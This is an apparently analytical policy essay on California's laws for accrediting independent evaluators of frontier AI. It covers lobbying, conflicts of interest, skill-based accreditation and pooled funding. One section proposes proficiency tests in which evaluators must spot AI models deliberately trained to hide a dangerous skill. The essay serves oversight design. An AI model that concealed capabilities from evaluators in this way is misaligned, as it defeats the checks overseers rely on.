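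A different change can be traced to a documented request. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, asked that the governor not appoint nearly all the commissioners. The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis, which CalMatters carries, reports that McNerney responded by giving the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. Encode's influence here does not appear to have harmed the public.

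In August legislators removed the commission. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The privacy committee suggested solving this with more staff or expert working groups. Under the final law, an agency writes the criteria with the help of working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies.

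The Chamber's criticism may have contributed to the decision to abandon the commission, but there were other reasons. Assembly budget staff thought the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and the state's Department of Technology complained that the commission's work would overlap with duties under an existing AI law. Cost-cutting alone could explain the resulting text, except for the guarantee that engineers from AI companies would have a place on the working groups. Earlier drafts required working groups but didn't say who should sit on them, so someone chose to add that guarantee in August. Industry influence is a plausible explanation, but AI safety experts got the same guarantee.

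The change also makes the list of supporters misleading. The Alliance for Secure AI had praised the plan for a permanent commission, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, had wanted a central body for AI policy since 2024. Both are listed as supporting the law, although it creates neither a permanent commission nor a central body.

### What accountants gained and lost

The June draft also reserved a commission seat for the president of the California Board of Accountancy, the state agency that licenses accountants. The July draft gave the seat to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and has experience with AI. A regulator is supposed to protect accountants' clients and the public, while a representative of the profession could be expected to protect accountants' interests. The same amendments directed the commission to align its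 criteria with existing audit standards and consider the work of professional accountancy bodies.

The committee's analysis attributes these amendments to "further stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders. The bill's file contains no letter from accountants, though they are the most obvious candidates. Starbridge's *California Board of Accountancy Legislative Committee Legislative Committee Meeting* summarizes a meeting at which a committee of the Board discussed concerns about criteria, oversight and professional standards for AI auditors who are not accountants. The Board may have wanted those auditors to meet requirements as strict as those it sets for accountants, which would protect clients and also shield accountants from cheaper competitors.

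Accountants lost their seat when the commission was removed from SB 813 on 24 August, and two days later legislators also deleted them from the list of groups for the agency to consult. The alignment clause remained. The deletions suggest that any influence the profession had over the bill was limited by the end.

Capture is plausible in AB 1405, the bill on registering AI auditors, and more so than in SB 813, because the accountants kept the exemption they gained. CalMatters' copy of a July 2025 committee analysis describes the bill's rules in detail and mentions no exemption for accountants. The enacted law contains one, so the text changed in the profession's favour. The available evidence does not show who asked for the exemption.

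### The payment clause

The 24 August draft of SB 813 defined an IVO as an organisation without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. In the most important late change to the bill, legislators removed the word "financial" on 26 August and allowed IVOs to accept "reasonable market rates" from that company. They suspended one of their joint rules the same day, and both houses passed the bill four days later. A summary for Assembly members still said the bill required IVOs to be financially independent, although it also mentioned the payments.

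Developers benefited because they could keep choosing and paying their evaluators. But the stricter wording would also have caused problems for small evaluators. A laboratory that earns $3 million of its $4 million income from one developer clearly depends on that developer. A consultancy with $50 billion in sales could take $100 million from the same developer and argue that it isn't dependent, since the money is only 0.2 per cent of its income.

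The strict wording might also have covered free use of a developer's models. According to a news report reposted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving the company. METR could hardly have done that work without access to OpenAI's models, and few evaluators could afford to pay for such access.

Legislators therefore had a respectable reason to soften the rule. They could have done so more carefully, for instance by limiting the share of income an IVO may draw from one client, as US rules do for credit rating agencies. Instead they removed the ban on financial dependence and left the agency to ensure that money does not affect an IVO's judgement. Capture is plausible, since the change helped developers and weakened a protection for the public. But nobody asked for the change in the letters in the bill's file,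 and almost every evaluator that hoped to be paid had a reason to want it.

There is no record of Anthropic requesting changes to SB 813, so the claim that it steered the bill is unsupported. It might seem the most likely source of the changes because it supported the final bill and pays Accenture for evaluation. The July analysis does not list Anthropic as a supporter, but it was listed as one by 30 August. Its letter uses the distinction that legislators introduced on 26 August, between audits of a company's internal controls and technical assessments of its models. Anthropic may have asked for the changes in return for its support, or it may have read the new draft and liked it.

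### What each group wanted from an evaluator

CalMatters' list of SB 813's supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the annual audits in Illinois. OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY are members of BSA, the Business Software Alliance, which welcomed the changes of 24 August but opposed SB 813 to the end. A trade group's position is often a compromise, so BSA's letter does not establish what these three members thought of the bill.

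| Group | What it wanted | Applicants who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom | Subject experts who set standards and verify results; accreditation of evaluators | Specialist evaluators, including Fathom if it still wanted the role |
| Anthropic | Technical ability to assess advanced models | Specialist laboratories |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and allies | Certified professionals who answer for misconduct and keep clients' secrets | Accountants and other established professions |
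| BSA | National and international standards and accreditation | Large certifiers and compliance firms |
| AI audit firms | Proof of practical experience, with accreditors to check it | Firms that already audit AI |

The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups said in a letter opposing AB 1405 that they wanted auditors who were "standards-based and standards-bound professionals", with credentials and legal consequences for negligence. These are sensible requirements for anyone who will see a company's secrets. But even without an explicit preference for accountants, they would have favoured them, because accountants already have a licence, a disciplinary board and a duty of confidentiality, while a new laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities has none of these.

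BSA objected instead that SB 813 contained too few safeguards to ensure that IVOs were competent. The criticism is fair, because SB 813 requires "sufficient technical expertise" and leaves an agency to work out what that means. BSA proposed building on national and international accreditation. This would spare companies from different rules in every state, which are a real burden, especially for small firms. It would also suit businesses that already hold international accreditation.

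AI audit firms wanted accreditation for their own reasons. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says that clients cannot tell who is able to do the work, and that an applicant with an impressive online profile may never have done an audit. Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the field. Accreditation would help buyers avoid bad auditors, but if it rewarded past audits, it would also give BABL AI an advantage over newcomers.

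Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, told Fathom that people will always doubt an auditor paid by the company it audits. He wants accreditors to supervise auditors, much as they do in other industries. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, put more weight on knowledge of the setting where a system will be used. For instance, a test of an AI system for drivers has to measure whether it distracts them. She would tell evaluators what an assessment should achieve instead of prescribing each test, which would allow firms to use unusual methods.

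Sullivan's approach would favour firms that are good at following procedures, and Chowdhury's would favour people who understand a particular industry. Each recommendation resembles what the speaker's own firm does. That doesn't make either one wrong, because people usually choose work they think matters, and they also learn its importance by doing it. Fathom chose whom to interview, so the essay is better evidence of what some audit firms want than of what the whole field thinks.

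Civil society groups were divided. Oakland Privacy supported AB 1405 because a public register would help companies find qualified auditors. TechEquity Action also supported AB 1405 but opposed the early version of SB 813, which it saw as handing government authority to private bodies. Its coalition wanted legislators to define independence and acceptable risk themselves before anyone delegated such decisions. This approach would not have favoured any particular type of evaluator, but it would have required legislators to settle technical questions on which evaluators still disagree.

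### Opposing both the audits and the criteria

The trade groups' arguments were somewhat circular. They opposed AB 1405, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complaining that it lacked standards for audits and rules of conduct for auditors. The privacy committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was that no framework existed for deciding who could do them. McNerney then offered such a framework in SB 813. BSA called it premature because the field was still developing, and TechNet and the Chamber objected to a separate framework for one state.

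A company that wants no audits could argue for years that no auditor is qualified because no criteria exist, and respond to any proposed criteria by saying that the field is too young to have them. BSA openly preferred that companies assess their own systems, which it considered more workable than outside audits.

The groups' arguments may be honest. Someone can reasonably oppose state criteria and still want national ones, and bad early criteria could do lasting harm. A good test of the groups' sincerity would be whether they support strict national criteria when Congress considers them.

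Proposals for mandatory audits had failed several times in California by July 2026. Legislators removed audit requirements from SB 53, the law on frontier developers, before it passed. They also removed audit requirements from SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on AI in health care. The governor vetoed a fourth bill, an earlier version of which required audits of chatbots for children.

The pattern fits what experts told researchers before SB 813 existed. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on US AI policy how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, thirteen advocacy and ten influence over academic research. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Carpenter and Moss would call weakening the rules "corrosive capture".

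Industry opposition plausibly led legislators to drop the audit requirements. The motive is clear, the letters are public and the same thing happened in bill after bill. But the privacy committee offered the letters only as a "possible explanation", and legislators could have shared the worry that there were not enough competent auditors. Either way, California's law sets criteria for evaluators' work that no one has to buy.

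### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic has changed its mind about mandatory testing. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement in some form, but thought nobody yet knew what form would be appropriate. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks had arrived and compared AI models to aeroplanes. He wanted a qualified third party to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block the release of any model that failed to meet high standards.

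At the same time, the company published a policy framework, which CalMatters' committee analysis quotes at length. The framework would give developers six months to hire at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest report on their risks, and could expect reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions.

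The framework's eligibility criteria are brief. An evaluator may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the review must be free of "major conflicts of interest". The framework does not specify whether a large fee counts as a financial interest. It recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators need not depend on any one company. It also recommends funding to help new organisations enter the field, and suggests that governments publish standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system.

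There is no evidence that Anthropic designed the six-month deadline to hurt competitors, though a critic could see it as a way to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic already works with METR and others, so it could comply more easily than a company that had never dealt with an outside evaluator. But its largest competitors also use outside testers, and the framework could also delay Anthropic's own releases.

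The proposals would still suit evaluators that Anthropic already knows. Reviewing a risk report requires the ability to question a developer's reasoning about its own models, which METR has done. An accounting firm would struggle to do this, and an academic group that studies harm to consumers might too. The proposals may simply reflect the risks that Anthropic considers most serious, but a legislature that adopted the framework would also adopt that judgement.

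### Evaluators inside the company, and what they may publish

Anthropic has since let METR employees work inside the company, and its partnership with Accenture is for the same kind of embedded evaluation. The main advantage is that embedded evaluators can watch how the company uses a model and ask follow-up questions. An outsider with a few weeks of access may not know which questions to ask. The disadvantages are that embedded evaluators get to know the people whose work they judge and need the company's permission to stay.

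Embedded work is hard to reconcile with Kalkar and colleagues' argument that whoever pays for an evaluation should not control its findings. It could also worsen the "monoculture" of evaluators and developers that the Center for Democracy & Technology warned about. Kalkar and colleagues work in evaluation and would gain from rules that made evaluators more powerful, but their argument is still good because it does not depend on trusting them.

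The sharpest disagreement is over what evaluators may publish. Under Anthropic's June framework, evaluators must keep secret such things as confidential intellectual property and details of a model's design, cost or size, but a developer should generally not restrict what else they publish, including criticism of its conduct. The trade groups that opposed AB 1405 wanted auditors to protect "shareholder interests" as well as trade secrets, and to disclose such information only when the law compelled them.

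Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment tested the more generous approach. The company's reason was that the removed evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason may fit the framework's exception for intellectual property, and a government worried about a race between developers might even agree with it.

Nearly any good evidence about a frontier model could help a competitor. If an evaluator reports how much a model sped up research, the public learns about a risk, but rivals also learn what is possible. The exception could therefore cover much of what makes an assessment convincing, and the company under assessment decides how far the exception reaches. Readers are left with only METR's conclusions and reputation. This favors well-known evaluators, because a new evaluator with the same conclusions and redactions would have a much harder time persuading anyone.

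The framework partly remedies this by asking evaluators to say whether the redactions in a developer's public risk report were appropriate, but it does not clearly provide the same check on redactions to the evaluator's own review. SB 813 also does little to help. It does not require IVOs to publish anything about the models they assess, and its redaction rules apply to their annual reports on methods and funding. An IVO could therefore meet every criterion in the law even if its contract forbade it to publish its findings.

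### How far the rules depend on frontier developers

Some critics claim that the rules for AI evaluation are being built around the companies that evaluators are supposed to check. Much of the evidence supports a modest version of this claim. California guarantees places in its working groups to developers' engineers but not to consumer groups, and Illinois auditors mainly check developers against frameworks the developers wrote themselves. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would respond to the developer's own account of its risks.

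There are practical reasons for this. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and an auditor needs a written document to audit against. Evaluators have also begun to write their own rules, including a standard called AEF-1. Developers and the wider technology industry want different things. Anthropic supported SB 813, while BSA, TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and Anthropic wanted mandatory tests that many other companies would not want to pay for.

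The agency has until January 2028 to write California's criteria, so the stronger claim that frontier developers have captured them is unsupported. So far, developers have gained a guaranteed place in the discussion, which could lead to better criteria or to ones more convenient for them.

We may be able to tell the difference later if the agency keeps good records. SB 813 requires it to report to the legislature on what the working groups found, but not to say who proposed each criterion or who objected. The committee's record of the July amendments on accountants already has a similar gap. It names Encode as the source of the request that the Speaker appoint a commissioner, but records everyone else's requests as "stakeholder feedback", so we don't know who wanted a practising accountant in place of the regulator.

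## Entry rules that keep the evaluation market open

California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria for AI evaluators, so it can still choose ones that a capable newcomer could meet. Older industries have tried several of the rules it might use, but nobody has tested them on AI evaluators. Much of the case for them therefore rests on comparison with those industries and on reasoning about incentives.

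### Testing skill instead of counting years

An agency that wants competent evaluators can test all applicants on cases with known answers, regardless of how long the applicants have been in business. For example, a test provider could train some AI models to hide a dangerous skill, leave others unaltered, and see whether an applicant can tell them apart. The test needs the unaltered models because an applicant could otherwise get a perfect score by flagging every model.

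A short test would be unreliable. Suppose a good evaluator detects a hidden skill 90 per cent of the time and a weak evaluator detects it 60 per cent of the time. With five altered models and a pass mark of four, the good evaluator has a 92 per cent chance of passing and the weak one has a 34 per cent chance. With 20 altered models and a pass mark of 16, their chances are 96 and 5 per cent. Even then, a weak evaluator that took three such tests would have about a one in seven chance of passing at least once, so the provider should limit retakes.

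Kalkar and colleagues take the idea from forensic science, where proficiency tests check how well laboratory staff analyse evidence. They want test providers to follow ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for such tests. Where feasible, they would also hide test cases in evaluators' routine work, because a firm that knows it is being tested can assign its best people. The reporters who offered notified bodies a fictitious hip implant ran such a blind test. Blind tests would be harder to arrange in AI, since a developer would have to pretend that the altered model was its own.

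The provider would also need new models regularly, because applicants may share the answers. Competition among providers could make the tests easier. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that organisations that certify AI auditors may lower their standards to work faster and more cheaply, and they want policymakers to set a minimum standard. An agency could also choose the test provider, so that applicants cannot shop for an easy exam.

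Kalkar and colleagues would make an organisation's designation depend on its staff holding current professional certificates. This requirement could bring back the barrier that the test removed if the certifier required an expensive course or several years' employment. An exam open to anyone would avoid this.

No study shows that AI evaluators with high test scores or long experience find more problems in real work, but a test at least resembles the job.

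### Approval for one kind of work

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, points out that the term "third party risk assessment" covers many different activities. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. An organisation that is good at one of these may be poor at another.

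An agency can approve each evaluator for a stated kind of work. In an example from Kalkar and colleagues, an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not be entitled to assess cyberattack skills. A small laboratory could then enter the market with one speciality, and a large firm could not use its approval for checking records to sell tests of biological risk.

If the categories are too narrow, an evaluator has to pay for several applications, and some categories may attract only one firm. Dangers that combine two fields may also go unexamined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City as a warning. A 2021 law there required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have defined them too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much.

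Kalkar and colleagues would accept a group of organisations, or a firm with specialist subcontractors, for work that needs several specialities, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable. Users of the evaluation report would know who must answer for mistakes, and specialists could take part without building a complete firm.

The risk with joint applications is that large firms will always lead them. A consultancy could win the contract, hire a laboratory to do the difficult tests, and leave the worst results out of the summary. An agency could guard against this by having specialists sign their own findings and by counting the work toward every member's record, so that a laboratory can later apply alone.

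### Rules and facilities for small firms

Accreditors can require less paperwork from smaller applicants, but they should not relax security requirements for them, because a theft does the same damage whatever the evaluator's size. Kalkar and colleagues would set protections according to the information an evaluator handles.

It is less clear whether a small evaluator should be allowed to run smaller tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide notes that evaluators often lack resources but leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice. Until someone settles that, an agency would do better to reduce small firms' costs than to accept weaker evidence from them.

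Shared facilities are one way to do this. If a secure testing site costs $2 million a year, a laboratory that does four evaluations a year would have to add $500,000 to the price of each. If ten such laboratories shared the site, the cost would fall to $50,000 per evaluation.

Computing power can be another large expense. To investigate an incident at OpenAI, METR relied on $400,000 in free credits from the company, which is an awkward substitute for a computing budget. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the incident, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

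Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, suggest that governments give researchers money and computing power, publish testing tools, and negotiate access to models on evaluators' behalf. The UK AI Security Institute already publishes a testing tool called Inspect and has announced an *Engineering Playbook* for evaluators (UK AISI, 2026). These help newcomers start work, but a tool is of limited use without access to the model.

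A shared site must protect evaluators' secrets as well as developers'. If a developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train its model to answer them. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing companies' private AI systems, argues that current arrangements do particularly little to keep evaluators' information private. A neutral operator could hold both the model and the test and release only the results.

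Such an operator would have considerable power because it could give a favoured evaluator the earliest dates. It should therefore publish how long each user waits and do no evaluations of its own. A single site would also be an attractive target for thieves.

### Provisional status and the number of evaluators

A provisional designation lets an evaluator work under close supervision before it has a track record. The agency might re-check the evaluator's first three evaluations in full, then decide whether to approve it, extend the trial or refuse it. This would spare newcomers the circular test that new credit rating agencies faced, in which they needed to be recognized already in order to gain recognition.

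Buyers may avoid provisional evaluators if they can hire a fully approved one. The agency can prevent this by starting every evaluator on provisional status, including large consultancies. That would be fair in 2028, when no AI evaluator will have an official record, and it would avoid a grandfather clause.

Provisional status has little direct precedent. The SEC temporarily exempted small rating agencies from its revenue limit for a similar purpose, but the exemptions did not involve re-checking the agencies' ratings. Kalkar and colleagues propose a method of supervision that would suit provisional evaluators, though they propose it for all evaluators. Officials would review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, important ones and ones that drew credible complaints, then accept the work, require corrections or declare it seriously deficient. Re-checking is expensive because the second team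 needs much the same skill and access as the first.

Connecticut's cap of five IVOs makes supervision easier, but it could exclude a sixth applicant that is better than any of the five or is the only one that knows about a neglected danger.

Official testers can miss problems that outsiders find, as happened with face recognition. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, did not measure differences between demographic groups in its regular tests until an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem. For years, the agency therefore missed that systems could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Gender Shades needed no official approval, so the case supports protecting unofficial testing as much as approving more evaluators.

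Removing a cap can also do harm. The vehicle inspection studies suggest that extra testers make testing more lenient when the tested party chooses among them, so a state should open its list fully only if someone else assigns the work. If a state needs a cap for a pilot, it could fill the places by test score, choose evaluators who cover several kinds of danger, and announce when the cap will end.

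### Deadlines, appeals and expiry

A slow decision can exclude a small firm as effectively as a refusal. If a laboratory pays $80,000 a month in wages, waiting nine months costs it $720,000, while an accounting firm can cover its wages from its other business. SB 813 sets no deadline for decisions, whereas decisions on US rating agencies' applications have had a 90-day deadline since the 2006 reform. The bill's final text, on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (2026), provides no appeal against a refusal, although it requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

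The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval could let in a careless evaluator, and automatic refusal would allow the agency to reject applicants by ignoring them. A compromise would be to grant provisional status to any applicant that has passed the security and conflict-of-interest checks.

The agency should explain refusals in writing, so that applicants can fix the problem and outsiders can see whether it applies the same standard to everyone. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits US engineering degrees, as a precedent for published criteria, expert review, regular reassessment and formal appeals. But a large firm can pay lawyers to appeal a deserved refusal for years. A short timetable for appeals and a panel with no competitors on it would reduce that advantage.

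Accreditation criteria should expire. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria "regularly" but sets no deadline, and the SEC used its undefined test for rating agencies from 1975 to 2007. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers, so a criterion that lasted three years would span about eighteen releases. If every criterion lapsed after three years unless the agency published evidence for keeping it, firms that benefit from an old rule could no longer preserve it by delaying a review.

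Letting entry rules expire every three years gives lobbyists a new chance to influence them each time, and evaluators may hesitate to invest in meeting a rule that might disappear. An important safeguard could also lapse by accident, which could be worse than keeping an outdated rule. Security and conflict-of-interest requirements should therefore stay in force until the agency replaces them, while rules about experience and credentials should expire.

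### Who writes the criteria

The people who write the criteria could defeat all these rules, for instance by designing a skill test around their own firm's methods. California guarantees seats in its working groups to AI companies' engineers and AI safety experts. A more balanced group of twelve might have three developers, three existing evaluators, three people from universities or small laboratories, and three who represent users of the results. No single interest could then outvote the others. The group would work more slowly, and some members would need help with technical questions.

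The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited people to a workshop on the qualifications and independence to require of evaluators of the most capable AI models. The office selected participants for their experience of evaluations, their influential writing on the subject, or both, and gave applicants nine days to apply. These selection criteria are a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but they can easily let established experts predominate, and many of those experts will work for organisations that the rules would cover. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that discussions among established organisations may not help newcomers, but that admitting everyone could lower the quality of the discussions.

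Members should disclose their interests, as some authors already do. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece on who audits AI auditors, states that its author's firm sells accredited AI assurance. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on 39 experts, discloses that Google supported the project. Disclosure helps readers decide which recommendations to examine more closely, though it does not make the advice impartial.

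It also has to cover the right interests. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote the standard AEF-1 for its own field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's employment check covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It misses people who left recently or are discussing a job, while the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself. The gap does not prove that the Forum's members were protecting their careers, but outsiders might have noticed it sooner.

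A public record would make such questions easier to answer. The agency could publish every draft, list its meetings with interested parties, and note who asked for each change and why the agency agreed. Californians would then know, for example, whether accountants requested the alignment clause in SB 813. Some people would speak less frankly, and others would try to avoid official meetings, but the record would require little more than staff time.

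Small organisations also need money to take part. If the group meets for 24 days and the agency pays each member $1,000 a day, five members from small laboratories and consumer groups would cost $120,000. The agency cannot pay firms that do not exist yet, but it could appoint someone to represent them and ask whether a new laboratory could meet each requirement.

Finally, people who vote on the criteria should not apply for accreditation under them. This is difficult in a small field where most experts work for evaluators or developers. Kalkar and colleagues offer a workable compromise in their plan for assigning evaluations, which lets companies and applicants give technical advice but not vote. Voting members could also agree to wait a year before joining an applicant, as an early draft of SB 813 required of commissioners.

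The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one institution provide accreditation, funding and independence. A small laboratory might find one office easier to deal with than three. But anyone who captured that office would influence both who qualifies and who gets paid, so the people who write its criteria would need to be kept especially separate from the rest of its staff.

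### When experts disagree about methods

The main objection to skill tests is that AI evaluation has few validated methods, so the test may reward one school of thought. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) calls current practices "strikingly thin". NIST has proposed a general standard for AI testing that would avoid detailed instructions on methods because the methods are changing so fast. If NIST, the country's standards agency, does not want to prescribe a method, a state agency will struggle to decide which evaluators have used the right one.

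An agency that wants a ready-made exam might use the guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, measures of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people perform a task. The guide acknowledges these limits and warns that automation can favour whatever is easy for a machine to score. But an exam with the same limits would still give no credit to an evaluator that specialises in the omitted work.

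Planted faults do not fully solve this, because someone has to imagine the fault before planting it. A laboratory that copied NIST's old face recognition tests perfectly would have missed the differences between groups. Some jobs also have no agreed answers to test against. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that no clean benchmark exists for an AI agent that judges whether a customer's dispute with an insurer is valid.

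Supporters of skill tests can reply that requirements should be phased in. Kalkar and colleagues would begin with what officials can check now, such as relevant expertise and documented quality controls, and add methods once researchers have validated them. Forensic science validates methods through scientific foundation reviews, which examine the evidence for a method and the conditions under which it works. An agency could also start its skill tests with faults that every school recognises, such as a model revealing a password it was told to protect.

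This plan is weak because its first stage favours organisations that are good at paperwork. Accounting firms and certifiers already document their quality controls, and some could win approval without being able to find a dangerous ability. By the time the agency adds a harder test, they will have clients and could lobby to delay it. They will also have produced much of the evidence about which methods work.

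The agency could reduce this problem by setting the dates of later stages in advance and refusing exemptions for evaluators it has already approved. It could also collect test cases from rival schools and publish separate scores for each set. If one group of evaluators does well only on its own cases, the agency will at least know where the schools disagree.

### Four applicants and two lists

In a hypothetical example, an agency is choosing between two lists of accreditation criteria, one based on an applicant's history and resources and the other based mainly on its skill.

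| Requirement | History list | Skill list |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One approval for all work | Separate approvals for cyberattacks, biological risks, loss of control, and audits of safety frameworks |
| Competence | Three years of contracts with large companies | Finds 16 of 20 planted faults, with no more than two false alarms |
| Resources | 20 staff and $10 million of insurance | Procedures and insurance suited to the job |
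| Security | Its own secure site | Its own or a shared secure site |
| Conflicts | No shares in the assessed company | Also covers recent jobs, job talks, consulting and competitors' stakes |
| Initial status | Full | Provisional, with three evaluations re-checked |

The applicants are a four-person laboratory that opened eight months ago, a university group of twelve, an accounting firm with thousands of staff, and an AI safety evaluator with 60 staff and four years of contracts. The accounting firm and the safety evaluator each have a secure site and enough insurance.

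| Applicant | History list | Skill list |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist laboratory | Refused | Approved for cyberattacks, with 17 faults found |
| University group | Refused | Finds 18 biological faults; approved as part of a consortium |
| Accounting firm | Approved for everything | Approved for framework audits, with 18 found; refused for cyberattacks, with 7 found |
| AI safety evaluator | Approved for everything | Approved for loss of control, with 17 found; refused for biological risks on its own, with 12 found |

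Under the history list, the laboratory fails every requirement except the ban on shares. The university group has studied biological risks for seven years, but it has never worked under contract and has too few staff. The two established organisations qualify for every kind of assessment, so a developer could hire the safety evaluator for a biological one even though it would miss eight of the 20 planted faults.

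Under the skill list, the laboratory can use a shared site. One of its founders left a developer nine months ago, just before the laboratory opened, and cannot take part in work on that company, so three people remain to do it. The university group passes the biological test but cannot promise to finish on a commercial timetable, so it joins the safety evaluator, which manages the project and is responsible for the result.

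The conflict rules also affect the established applicants. The accounting firm sells $30 million of AI advice a year to one developer, so it cannot audit that developer, though it can audit others. One of the safety evaluator's employees is discussing a job with a developer, so that employee must leave any project involving that developer.

The rule on competitors' stakes addresses a situation that could already exist. According to Bak-Coleman, Anthropic invested in the company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but does not expressly bar a competitor of the assessed company from controlling the evaluator. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

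The skill list admits all four applicants and matches each to work it can do, but it takes much more effort to run than the history list, which an official could apply in an afternoon. The agency has to prepare four sets of 20 faults, add cases without faults, and re-check twelve evaluations.

The result also depends on who designs the test. The university group specialises in measuring whether a model helps people carry out laboratory tasks. If the biological test consisted only of automated question sets, the group might find nine faults and the safety evaluator 17. The agency would then refuse the university group under the same written criteria, and the refusal would look fair. To let outsiders check for this, the agency should publish test cases once it stops using them, along with the names and employers of the people who wrote them.

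## Funding, assignment and conflict rules that keep evaluators independent

Skill tests can screen out evaluators that would miss a dangerous ability, but they cannot stop a skilled evaluator from going easy on a client. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls them. A company that reviews itself gets 0, a second team under the same managers gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the company gets 2. To get 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by someone other than the company and have enforceable rights of access. The AI laws in California, Illinois and Connecticut allow arrangements that would get only 2.

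A legislature that wants more independence has several options, which it can combine.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment with limits | The developer | The developer | The developer can hire someone more lenient next year |
| Pooled levy | An administrator | Developers, through a common fund | Everything depends on the administrator |
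| Random or rotating assignment | A lottery or timetable | The developer or a fund | The evaluator may lack the right skills |
| Regulator-ordered review | The regulator, or the company on its orders | The company | It may come only after something has gone wrong |
| Public evaluator | The government | Taxpayers, industry fees or both | Politicians can put pressure on staff |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other financial firm to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator with this power could normally let developers hire their own evaluators and order a review when a report looked weak, but it would have to be able to notice the weakness.

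The British system also suggests that who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. A reviewer whom the regulator appoints at a set fee has little to gain from pleasing the firm, even though the firm pays. If a common fund paid evaluators but developers still chose them, evaluators would still compete to please developers.

### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for taking both decisions away from developers. A law would require developers to pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale based on how many model families they have, how much the models change and how hard they are to assess. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign work to evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators could take part in governing the administrator.

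For each evaluation, the administrator would invite qualified evaluators to submit a plan and a price. It would reject plans with inadequate methods, security or staff before comparing prices. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee assignments. If several evaluators were suitable, the administrator would rotate the work among them or hold a competition that did not favour incumbents or depend on price alone.

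The administrator would pay in stages, for instance when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered its final report. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator would not need to see the findings, so it would be harder for anyone to use the money to influence them.

Only part of the fund would go to ordinary evaluations. The administrator would keep a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block its use. The administrator would also use the fund to give grants for shared methods and new entrants, publish combined findings, and cover its own costs.

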